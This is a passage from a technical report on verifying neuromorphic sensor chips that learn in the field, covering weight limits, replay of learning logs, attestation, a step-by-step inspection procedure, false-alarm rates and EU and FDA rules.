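If weights keep changing, the certificate can limit how far they move. The sample certificate requires each learned weight to stay between 20 and 80, which an inspector can check quickly. But limits on single weights still allow large changes in the chip's behavior. Suppose ten hidden neurons spike at the sound of a crack, and the crack neuron fires when its input reaches 400. With all ten weights at 50, the input is 500 and the neuron fires. If they fall to 20, the input is only 200 and the neuron doesn't fire, even though every weight is within its limits.

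A limit on the total change gives a firmer guarantee. If $\Delta w_i$ is the change in weight $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when hidden neuron $i$ spikes and 0 otherwise, then for any pattern of spikes the neuron's input changes by at most

$$\Bigl|\sum_i \Delta w_i\, s_i\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_i |\Delta w_i| = B$$

If the certificate caps $B$ at 99, the input for the crack pattern can't drop below 401 in that time step, regardless of what the chip has learned.

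A cap of 99 leaves little room for learning. Each output neuron has 128 incoming weights, so each weight could change by less than 0.8 on average. Under the timing rule in the sample certificate, one pair of spikes can change a weight by 19, so six such pairs would exceed the cap. Two pairs at the same synapse would push a weight of 50 past the upper limit of 80. A real certificate would need much smaller coefficients, but they would only delay the problem. Enough change to let a network adapt to winter may also be enough to make it miss a crack.

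The certifier can also use the learning rule to calculate a limit on how fast the weights can change. The rule for the viaduct nodes has a learning rate of 0.0001. If the two activity averages never exceed 1 and the weights stay moderate, one update can move a weight by at most about 0.0001. At one update a second, that is 0.06 in ten minutes, so a jump of 0.5 between two readings ten minutes apart can't have come from the certified rule. Over a day the limit is 8.6, which is probably too loose to be useful, so the certifier needs frequent snapshots of the learned weights.

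The limits also have to be enforced. In the 8-bit simulation by Hajizada and colleagues, weights stop only at −128 and 127. To keep them between 20 and 80, protected code would have to check them regularly and turn off learning when a weight reaches either limit. Otherwise, ordinary learning could make a sound chip fail its inspection.

### Replaying the learning

Replay gives stronger evidence. The device logs everything that influences learning, and the verifier repeats the calculation from the last certified weights. If the result matches the chip's weights bit for bit, the certified rule and the logged inputs fully explain those weights.

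*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a way to verify how a conventional network was trained. The developer builds a signed hash tree over the starting weights, the training settings, the random seeds, the hashes of the data and the order in which the data were used. A verifier checks the signature and the hashes, then repeats the training. A neuromorphic sensor would need to record the same items, with input spikes in place of training data, and would have to protect the log as the spikes arrive.

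The volume of input is the main obstacle. Suppose the network receives 1,000 spikes a second, and the device records each as a four-byte event with a neuron number and a time. The log grows by

$$1{,}000 \times 4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 346 \text{ MB a day}$$

or about 126 GB a year. That fits on a memory card, but protecting the data is harder. The 8 MHz microcontroller that Carpent and colleagues timed would need 2.8 seconds to hash each second of events, so it would never catch up. At the rate of the 110 MHz board that Kiri and colleagues used, the same events would take about 4 milliseconds.

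The certificate can reduce the size of the log by allowing learning only at certain times. If the chip learns for ten minutes a day, the log shrinks to 2.4 MB a day, or 876 MB a year. The device can discard inputs from the rest of the day, provided they leave no trace in any variable the learning rule will use later.

Repeating the calculation may be quick by comparison. In Hajizada and colleagues' system, Loihi 2 takes 0.33 milliseconds to classify one input and learn from it. At that speed, a second chip could repeat a year of learning at one input per second in about three hours, not counting data transfer.

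Recorded inputs can also be sensitive. A year of audio from a hospital sensor would contain private conversations, so the device should encrypt the log so that only the laboratory can read it. *PoLO* (2025), a proposal for proving who trained a network, lists privacy, overhead and forgery as weaknesses that later schemes inherit when they log and replay training.

### Why replay needs the random seed

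Loihi's learning hardware rounds weight changes up or down at random, so a verifier needs the same random seed to get the same weights. Suppose a weight is 50 and the rule calculates a change of 0.25. The weight goes up to 51 one time in four and otherwise stays at 50. After 100 of these changes, it will be 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A verifier with the seed can calculate the one correct value, but without it would have to accept anything from about 66 to 84 to pass 95% of honest results for this one weight, and a wider range for each weight when checking 512 of them.

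The verifier must also know how many random numbers the chip has already used. In the 8-bit simulation, each update uses a single random number to round all the weights, so if the replay misses one update, every later rounding may differ. The sample certificate does not fix the current state of the random number generator. For the verifier to start a replay mid-year, the device would have to log that state with each snapshot of the weights, as Berghoff also suggests for conventional training.

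Hajizada and colleagues use a fixed seed to break ties between patterns and describe the learning as bit-reproducible from run to run. Their emulation matched the chip's final accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. But two networks can have the same accuracy with different weights, so a certifier would still need to show that the verifier's simulator, or a second chip, reproduces every bit of the weights.

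Analog learning can't be replayed exactly because nobody can record all the noise that affects it. Each weight update has a programming error, the stored weight then drifts, and noise in analog neurons can change when they spike and therefore what they learn next. BrainScaleS-2 could log the measurements its digital processors use to calculate new weights. A verifier could then repeat the calculation, but would have to trust that the measurements were genuine.

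### Evidence from proof-of-learning

When exact replay is impossible, a verifier might accept results that are close enough, but research on proof-of-learning shows how risky this is. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a conventional network to prove that they trained it. The owner saves the weights at intervals, along with the settings and a record of which data went into each step. A verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training steps up to the next saved set, and accepts the result if it differs from that set by less than a threshold.

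The threshold is necessary because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly, and these differences build up. When Jia and colleagues repeated an entire training run of an image classifier with the same starting weights and data order, the new weights ended up 95.5% as far from the original ones as those of an independently trained network. When they restarted from the saved weights at every step, the distance was only 0.1% of that between independently trained networks. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the figure for a whole run to about 57%.

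In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) demonstrated practical forgery attacks on the method's tolerance-based check. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how networks learn.

Later work suggests that a tight threshold at least prevents one kind of forgery, in which someone falsely claims to have used different training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that, in two common number formats, replacing all the examples produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than those of an honest replay. In the less precise bfloat16 format, replacing one example in a hundred sometimes produced errors no larger than those of an honest replay. How much forgery a threshold can rule out therefore depends on how precisely an honest verifier can repeat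 the training.

Whole-number sums that stay within range come out the same in any order, so an auditor who repeats a digital neuromorphic chip's training can require the weights to match exactly. Conventional training needs more work to make this possible. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer gives the auditor extra information to remove rounding differences. The auditor then repeats the training, stores the weights in a hash tree and uses a binary search to find the step where the two runs diverge.

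Replaying only part of the log has the same weakness as spot checks of the weights. If an attacker has falsified one day in a year, replaying 30 random days misses it about 92% of the time. The verifier would have to replay 347 days to have a 95% chance of catching it. Choosing the days with the largest weight changes may help, but Berghoff warns that an attacker can spread a change over neighbouring stretches to make it less conspicuous. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a compact record of the weights, designed to stop an attacker from confining cheating to a few steps of conventional training. For a sensor with a few hundred learned weights, replaying the whole year is simpler.

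### When the certified rule learns the wrong thing

Even a perfect replay doesn't show that the weights are good. Someone could play misleading sounds through a loudspeaker next to the sensor, and the certified rule would learn from them. The log would be genuine and the replay would match, but the sensor might ignore the next crack. Berghoff notes that his scheme proves which data the network learned from but not that the data were free of manipulation.

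Ordinary inputs can do similar harm. Hajizada and colleagues compared several methods that learned 40 object classes one after another from unaltered video. Accuracy for each class ended an average of 65 percentage points below its peak with plain fine-tuning, and 13 points below with the Loihi 2 system. Accuracy fell partly because the task gets harder as the number of classes grows, but the fine-tuned model had also forgotten most of the early classes. A sensor exposed only to traffic noise for a year might similarly lose its ability to recognize the sound of a crack.

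A system that writes each pattern once can instead run out of slots. At one input a second, 300 sufficiently different sounds would fill the benchmark network in five minutes, and it could learn nothing more. The certificate should therefore limit the number of new patterns per day. The labels need protection too, because the host computer in the published system supplies the correct answer for each input, and nobody on a viaduct can do that between visits. It would be safer to store new patterns as "unknown" and let an engineer label them later.

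It is unclear how often deliberate attacks on learning would succeed. *Securing On-Chip Learning* (Nazari, Gubbi and colleagues, 2024) names adversarial manipulation of the learning process as a risk for spiking networks. Some published success rates come from simulated chips with simulated sensor data, so they are weak evidence about real hardware. Such attacks are still possible in principle, because a learning rule responds to falsified inputs as well as genuine ones.

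The sensor could limit the damage by running the frozen, certified network alongside the learning one and raising an alarm if either detects a crack. Bad inputs could then cause false alarms, but they could not suppress an alarm that the certified network would have raised. The railway would lose some of the benefit of learning, because the sensor could no longer learn to ignore harmless sounds that the frozen network mistakes for cracks.

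Replay is also useful after an attack. If the laboratory finds misleading sounds in the log for 12 May, it can start from the weights of 11 May and replay the rest of the year's log without those sounds. The sensor then keeps most of what it has learned.

### Accepting what passes a behavior test

A certifier may decide that the exact weights don't matter as long as the certified rule produced them and the network still works. The inspector checks the logged hashes of the learning settings, looks for writes that did not come from the learning hardware, and then runs the network on test recordings. This avoids storing the inputs the chip learned from, but without replaying them the inspector can't prove that learning alone produced the present weights.

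If the network makes no errors on $n$ independent recordings, the inspector can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about $3/n$. With 300 recordings of cracks, that limit is about 1%, but it applies only to cracks like those in the recordings. At ten seconds each, the recordings would take 50 minutes to play at normal speed.

The inspector should turn learning off for the test and include recordings of old conditions as well as recent ones, since a network that has adapted to summer may no longer recognize sounds recorded in winter. The certificate should state the pass mark for each kind of sound in advance, because a good overall average could hide a failure to recognize cracks.

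For the viaduct, exact replay and a behavior test work well together because replay detects weights that someone wrote directly, while the test can detect harm from genuine learning. If the device can't store enough input for replay, a frozen base with strict limits and a behavior test is a weaker alternative that needs far fewer resources.

### Pre-approved change in regulation

Regulators have faced the same question, because a product that learns may no longer be the one they approved. A 2022 amendment to US medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan, under which the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that such plans for AI-enabled devices include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them,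 and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should state whether the software makes the changes automatically and whether they may differ from one device to another.

Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after they go on the market, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

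Under both the FDA and European provisions, approval covers a range of future changes instead of one exact state, much as a certificate does when it limits learned weights. The FDA's description of changes corresponds to the list of weights that may change and the limits on them, and its protocol corresponds to the learning settings and the behavior test. The European provision also covers changes in performance, so limits on the weights alone would not be enough.

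Neither provision requires cryptographic evidence that a particular device has stayed within its plan. A manufacturer could provide such evidence with the methods above, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the planned changes are safe. The viaduct sensor isn't a medical device and may not count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the railway might have to write similar terms into its contract with the supplier. Anyone relying on either provision should check which version is in force and the dates from which it applies.

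## Carrying out the service visit and judging the evidence

When an inspector reaches the viaduct sensor, it holds a year of log entries and a set of weights that might not match its certificate. The order of the inspector's steps matters because some steps destroy evidence that others need. Inspectors of meters and gaming machines already verify sealed devices on site. The procedure below combines their practice with the methods from earlier sections but has not been tested on a neuromorphic chip.

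### How inspectors check meters and gaming machines

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) writes model rules for instruments such as water meters and shop scales. In OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), an inspector doing a field check first confirms that the certificate is valid and that the instrument fits its description, then checks the seals or the software's checksum, the parameters, and the software version. One way to check the parameters is to measure a known quantity with the instrument and see whether the result is correct.

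If the inspector's equipment reads values directly from the instrument, OIML puts the audit trail first. This time-stamped log of changes helps establish that the right software is responding. The instrument must also compute its hash immediately before sending it, so that it can't send a stored one instead.

One of the document's examples is an instrument whose neural network has a fixed structure but changing weights. The instrument hashes all its weights in a set order, logs the new hash at every change, and keeps the matching weight file for as long as national law requires. The log also names the source of each change, such as the learning facility, so that permitted learning doesn't have to trigger a new verification. This is close to what the viaduct sensor needs, but a chip that can change its weights every two time steps can't log every change, and naming the learning facility as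 the source doesn't show that it followed the certified rule.

In Europe, the legal metrology authorities cooperate through WELMEC, whose guides are advisory. WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026) has examiners check that evidence of a change lasts for the longest expected period between inspections, which is another reason to give the sensor's log room for more than one year of entries. After a prohibited change, the instrument must mark its results as invalid or provide evidence that they are. Examiners also use valid credentials to alter a protected item and see whether the instrument records the change. A laboratory could run the same test before deploying a sensor, by changing one learning coefficient and looking for the log entry.

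Gaming regulators focus on whether a machine runs the software a laboratory tested. The US National Indian Gaming Commission (NIGC) trains inspectors to compute a file's "signature", usually a hash or checksum, with the same tool the laboratory used. According to NIGC's *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018), the signature should match the one in the laboratory's certification letter.

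Missouri's rule on *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* is more specific about the hardware. The inspector connects to a port inside the locked cabinet without opening the separately locked compartment that holds the processor. The check must work without switching the machine off and on, and take no more than 20 minutes. The machine must keep the results until the next check or a loss of power, and the regulator must be able to extract a copy of its working memory.

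The 8 MHz microcontroller would exceed Missouri's time limit because it takes 37 minutes to hash the AKD1500's weights. The 110 MHz board would need only a few seconds. The Missouri rule specifies a MAC based on SHA-1, an older hash function, but a new sensor should use SHA-256.

Ontario's regulator, AGCO, requires critical game data to survive a loss of power, partly to allow time to transport and examine the storage device. A neuromorphic chip with volatile weights can't meet that requirement without a battery or a saved copy. AGCO's *Part E* also requires software that fails its own authentication to stop safely and notify the operator, and it requires an unalterable report of which software failed. The viaduct sensor can produce the report, but it has no operator to notify until the next visit.

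### The visit, step by step

1. Check that the certificate is valid and that the device number and chip revision match it. Every later comparison depends on having the right reference values.
2. Inspect and photograph the seals, screws and cable entries before touching them. Opening the case destroys this evidence.
3. Connect a second power supply and leave the device running. Volatile weights disappear when the power goes off.
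4. Authenticate the device and the inspector's reader to each other, so that neither exchanges data with an impostor.
5. Collect the log and request its closing entry, before events from the visit itself start to fill the buffer.
6. Have the root of trust copy the learning settings and then pause plasticity. The copy preserves the switches as they were in service, and the pause keeps the weights still while the device reads them.
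7. Send a nonce and take a fresh measurement, which shows the state of the chip on the day of the visit.
8. Compare the learning settings with the certificate, and only then the weights. Nobody can judge a learned weight without knowing which rule produced it.
9. Test the learning rule on synapses reserved for the purpose, to see whether the hardware applies the settings it stores.
10. Run the behavior tests with plasticity off, and hash the weights again afterwards to confirm that the tests did not train the chip.
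11. Reach a verdict using pass marks set in the certificate, so that the inspector doesn't have to choose them after seeing the results.
12. Restore or recertify the device, measure it once more, reseal it and start a new log.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the battery is often changed during a service visit. If the technician takes out the old battery first, the chip loses its learned weights and any uncertified network in its SRAM. The restart also resets the measured-boot register and makes RATA, the circuit that records the last write to memory, report a possible modification. If the device has already lost power when the inspector arrives, the inspector should copy its flash memory before restarting it.

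### Authenticating the device and the reader

The reader must verify that it is connected to the certified device. The device must also verify that the reader is genuine, because an impostor could read private recordings or drain the battery with repeated measurements. Each sends the other a nonce and signs the one it receives. The device checks the reader's key against a statement signed by the laboratory.

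An offline device can't receive a warning that a reader has been stolen. The laboratory can limit the damage by making each reader's key expire quickly, although this relies on the device's clock. The laboratory can also restrict readers to collecting evidence and running tests. A stolen reader then couldn't install a new network, because that would still require the laboratory's own signature.

OIML gives two examples of such exchanges. In one, the instrument computes a checksum over its program and a random challenge. In the other, it signs a random number to prove its identity. On a neuromorphic sensor, the root of trust should sign the nonce and the hashes together. Otherwise, compromised software could compute the checksum from a clean copy of the network and then have the root of trust prove the device's identity with its genuine key.

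A correct signature doesn't prove that the certified chip is inside the box on the viaduct. An attacker could keep the genuine sensor elsewhere and install a replacement that relays the inspector's questions to it by radio. The main protection is to inspect the seals and the case carefully. Playing a test sound at the microphone also helps, because the attacker would then have to relay the sound too.

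### Why the settings come before the weights

If the learning settings match, the inspector can apply the certificate's limits to the learned weights or start a replay. If they don't, the weights may have changed under an unknown rule, and comparing them with the certified rule's predictions could mislead the inspector.

The inspector also has to compare the hashes of the settings in the log, because a temporary change to the learning rate may leave the weights within their limits even though the certified rule would not have produced them.

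### A direct test of the learning rule

A hash shows which learning settings the chip stores, but not whether the learning hardware uses them correctly. A faulty circuit or a hardware Trojan could apply a different rule. The following test is an original proposal that nobody has tried on a chip as part of this work.

The certifier reserves a few synapses that have no connection to the working network but use the same stored learning rule. During the visit, the root of trust sets them to a known weight, turns on learning for them alone, and sends them spikes at known times. The inspector then compares the change in weight with the change the certified rule should produce.

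OIML describes similar tests for ordinary instruments. A scale can check itself with a built-in weight, and an inspector can check a data-processing unit's calculations by feeding it simulated sensor readings.

The sample certificate's timing rule is $\Delta w = -2\,x_0\,y_1 + 2\,y_0\,x_1$, with an impulse of 16 and a time constant of 10 steps. If the sending neuron spikes first and the receiving neuron follows $d$ steps later, the expected change is

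$$\Delta w = 2 \times 16 \times e^{-d/10}$$

If the receiving neuron spikes first, the change has the same size but the opposite sign. The table compares the certified rule with three altered ones. The first reverses the signs, the second has an impulse of 12 and a time constant of 20, and the third adds a term that lowers the weight by 1 each time the sending neuron spikes.

| Test pattern | Certified rule | Signs reversed | Impulse 12, time constant 20 | Extra term |
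|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, then receiver 5 steps later | +19.4 | −19.4 | +18.7 | +18.4 |
| Sender, then receiver 10 steps later | +11.8 | −11.8 | +14.6 | +10.8 |
| Receiver, then sender 5 steps later | −19.4 | +19.4 | −18.7 | −20.4 |
| Sender only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A single pattern is not enough, because the rule with the changed impulse and time constant gives almost the same result as the certified rule with a five-step delay, but the two differ by nearly 3 with a ten-step delay. The pattern with no receiving spike reveals the extra term most directly, because the certified rule should not change the weight in that case.

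Random rounding makes one trial ambiguous. A change of 19.4 is stored as 19 or 20, and a change of 18.7 as 18 or 19, so a result of 19 fits both rules. Averaging 64 trials reduces the random error to about 0.06, small enough to tell the rules apart. The inspector should repeat the trial rather than test 64 synapses at once, because the chip may round every weight in an update with the same random number, as in the 8-bit Loihi simulation described earlier.

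Each trial needs about 60 time steps, including a wait of around 50 for the traces to fade. At one millisecond per step, running all four patterns 64 times takes about 15 seconds. The test also advances the random number generator, so the device should save the generator's state beforehand and restore it afterwards. Otherwise, a later replay of the chip's learning would be incorrect.

The main weakness of the test is that the reserved synapses may not represent the others. Chips such as Loihi can hold several learning rules, so an attacker could leave the certified rule on the reserved synapses and put another on the crack neuron's synapses. The hash of the learning settings and connectivity therefore has to show that both sets of synapses use the same rule. A circuit that misbehaves only after a rare sequence of spikes would also pass the test, and varying the delays at each visit gives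 only a small chance of finding it.

On a chip with analog neurons or synapses, the result varies from trial to trial, so the inspector would have to compare the average with one recorded at certification and allow a tolerance. On BrainScaleS-2, where the learning rule is a program, the same program would have to update both the reserved synapses and the working ones.

### Testing behavior without training the chip

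The chip may still learn from the test recordings even if plasticity is off during the test, because the recordings leave activity in the traces that a learning rule can use once learning resumes. The device should clear the traces, or wait for them to fade, before it turns plasticity back on. Other settings may adapt too, such as stored means and variances on an analog chip, so the second hash should cover everything the certificate says the test must not change.

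OIML points out that a functional test of software that learns applies only to a snapshot of that software, so a pass in September is little evidence about the weights the chip will have in December. The device should therefore sign the test results together with the hash of the weights it used.

The same document suggests that national authorities may develop their own proprietary data for testing instruments in the field, particularly instruments that learn. The railway's secret crack recordings would serve the same purpose. If a reader could be stolen, it should hold only the recordings for that day's visits.

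The inspector also needs evidence that the outputs came from the chip. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe a system called APEX that provides this on small microcontrollers. A hardware module controls a one-bit flag that no software can set. The flag is 1 only if the chosen code ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption, nothing else wrote to data memory during the run, and nobody changed the code or its output before the measurement. The device then computes a MAC or signature over the flag, the code and the output.

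On the viaduct sensor, the chosen code would be the host program that sends a recording to the neural cores and collects their spikes. APEX would show that this program ran correctly, but the cores are outside the microcontroller that APEX monitors, so the flag would remain 1 even if someone had altered the weights inside them or fitted a circuit to the connection. The rule against other writes to data memory also means the processor would have to collect the spikes itself, without a DMA controller.

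### Interpreting the findings

GLI's *Field Services* (2019), a brochure from a gaming test laboratory, gives two possible reasons for a mismatch: the software has been corrupted or altered, or the machine contains the wrong version. On a neuromorphic chip, permitted learning and analog drift can also cause a mismatch, so the inspector has to look at which items differ.

| Finding | Likely explanations | Next action |
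|---|---|---|
| The hash matches, but the log has a gap | A power failure, deleted records, or a temporary change that somebody reversed | Compare the gap with the boot numbers, low-voltage entries and seals. Treat the sensor's reports from that period as unverified |
| The weights have changed, but the settings have not | Permitted learning, misleading inputs, a direct write or a failed memory cell | Find out which layer changed. In a fixed layer, treat the change as a fault or tampering. In a learned layer, check the limits, replay the log if possible and run the behavior tests |
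| The settings have changed, but the weights have not | A recent edit, an edit made while learning was off, an uncertified update or a failed memory cell | Keep plasticity off, save a copy of the settings, look for the write in the log and then restore the certified settings |
| Analog readings are out of tolerance in one region | Local heating, a faulty reading circuit, worn cells or a deliberate rewrite | Let the temperature settle and read again with the reference cells. Compare with the last visit, and save the readings before reprogramming |
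| The configuration has a valid signature but is outdated | A missed update, a technician who restored an old version, or a rollback attack | Check the rollback counter and the log entry for the load. Install the current version and review the reports made under the old one |
| The settings match, but the learning-rule test fails | A fault in the learning hardware, an error in the test set-up or a hardware Trojan | Repeat the test on other reserved synapses. If it fails again, keep learning off and send the chip to the laboratory |

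Changed settings with unchanged weights are among the more urgent findings. The network still behaves exactly as certified, but the weights may start to move in the wrong direction as soon as the inspector turns plasticity back on.

The inspector should give separate verdicts on the sensor's present state and on the past year. A sensor can match its certificate today and still have a three-week gap in its log. That sensor can go back into service, but the railway can't rely on the lack of alarms during those three weeks and may want an engineer to look at the concrete. WELMEC's requirement to mark results as invalid after a forbidden change has the same purpose.

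If the device fails, the inspector should save the weights, settings and log before repairing anything. Sending the chip to the laboratory preserves more evidence, but volatile weights need power throughout the journey. Replacing the sensor with a certified spare lets the monitoring continue.

Restoring a device returns it to the state its certificate already describes. Accepting a different state, for example because the sensor has learned something useful, is recertification and needs tests and a new signature from the laboratory. Either way, Carpent and colleagues regard an on-demand measurement as essential immediately before or after a software update, because the last scheduled measurement would be out of date. OIML also wants an instrument that supports remote verification to store the result, with the date and the identity of the authority. The next inspector can then check this record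 against the paperwork.

### Most alarms can be false

Tampering is probably rare, so even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Take 1,000 sensors, of which 5 have been altered, and a test that catches 95% of altered devices and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It gives

$$5 \times 0.95 = 4.75 \text{ real alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 995 \times 0.02 = 19.9 \text{ false ones}$$

About 25 alarms include 4.75 real ones, or 19%. If just one sensor in 1,000 had been altered, the share of real alarms would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows the true rate of tampering for neuromorphic devices, so an inspector shouldn't read a failed test as a 95% chance of tampering. A pass is more informative, because only about one in 3,900 of the sensors that pass has been altered.

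The railway can reduce false alarms by using a stricter threshold or by requiring a device to fail a second test. The table uses the same 1,000 sensors. The stricter test is assumed to catch 80% of altered devices and wrongly flag 0.5% of unaltered ones.

| Method | Alarms | Share that are real | Altered sensors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 24.7 | 19% | 0.25 |
| One test with a stricter threshold | 9.0 | 45% | 1.0 |
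| Two tests with independent errors | 4.9 | 92% | 0.5 |
| Two tests, where half the false alarms always recur | 14.7 | 31% | 0.5 |

The last row shows the limits of repeating the same test. GLI retests a gaming machine when its metering records disagree with the central system, and investigates further only if the machine fails again. That works well for random errors such as read noise, but an analog cell that has drifted out of tolerance will fail every time. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as playing crack recordings after a suspicious set of readings.

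Other evidence, such as a broken seal, also changes the odds that a flagged sensor has been altered. If one in five sensors with a broken seal has been altered, the same test is right about 92% of the time when it flags one of them. The inspector should therefore record the condition of the seals before seeing any test results, because the results could influence how the inspector interprets a scratched screw.

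Each added check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a visit includes ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of good sensors, a good sensor has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Across the fleet, that is about 180 false alarms. The certifier should set the threshold for each check so that the false-alarm rate for the whole visit is acceptable.

These figures apply mainly to noisy tests. A digital hash practically never differs unless a bit has changed or the device has misread or wrongly encoded the memory. A mismatch does not show its cause, and a failed memory cell may well be a more common cause than an attacker.

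### Record-keeping and integrity duties in EU law

Two EU laws partly overlap with the inspection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A sensor visited once a year has to store its logs for a year anyway, because nobody can collect them sooner.

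Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists data poisoning among the threats. Systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. A signed log and a check of the learning settings would be useful evidence of compliance, though the Act doesn't prescribe hashes or attestation.

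These articles probably do not apply directly to the viaduct sensor. The Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes safety components for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but not for railways. The same sensor on a road bridge might be covered if it counted as a safety component in managing traffic. The EU has changed the starting dates for high-risk systems since 2024, so a supplier should check them in the current consolidated text.

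The Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, is more likely to apply. It covers most products whose expected use includes a data connection to another device or a network. The sensor has no radio, but the port for the inspector's reader probably brings it within scope. The Act requires manufacturers to protect stored data, programs and configuration against unauthorized changes, and to make the product report any corruption. Products must also record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data or functions, although the user must be able to opt out. A railway that relies on these records should agree in its contract to leave recording on.

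As adopted, most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents started on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either. On an offline sensor, an attack in March may not be discovered until the September visit, so the inspector needs to know whom to call at the manufacturer that day.
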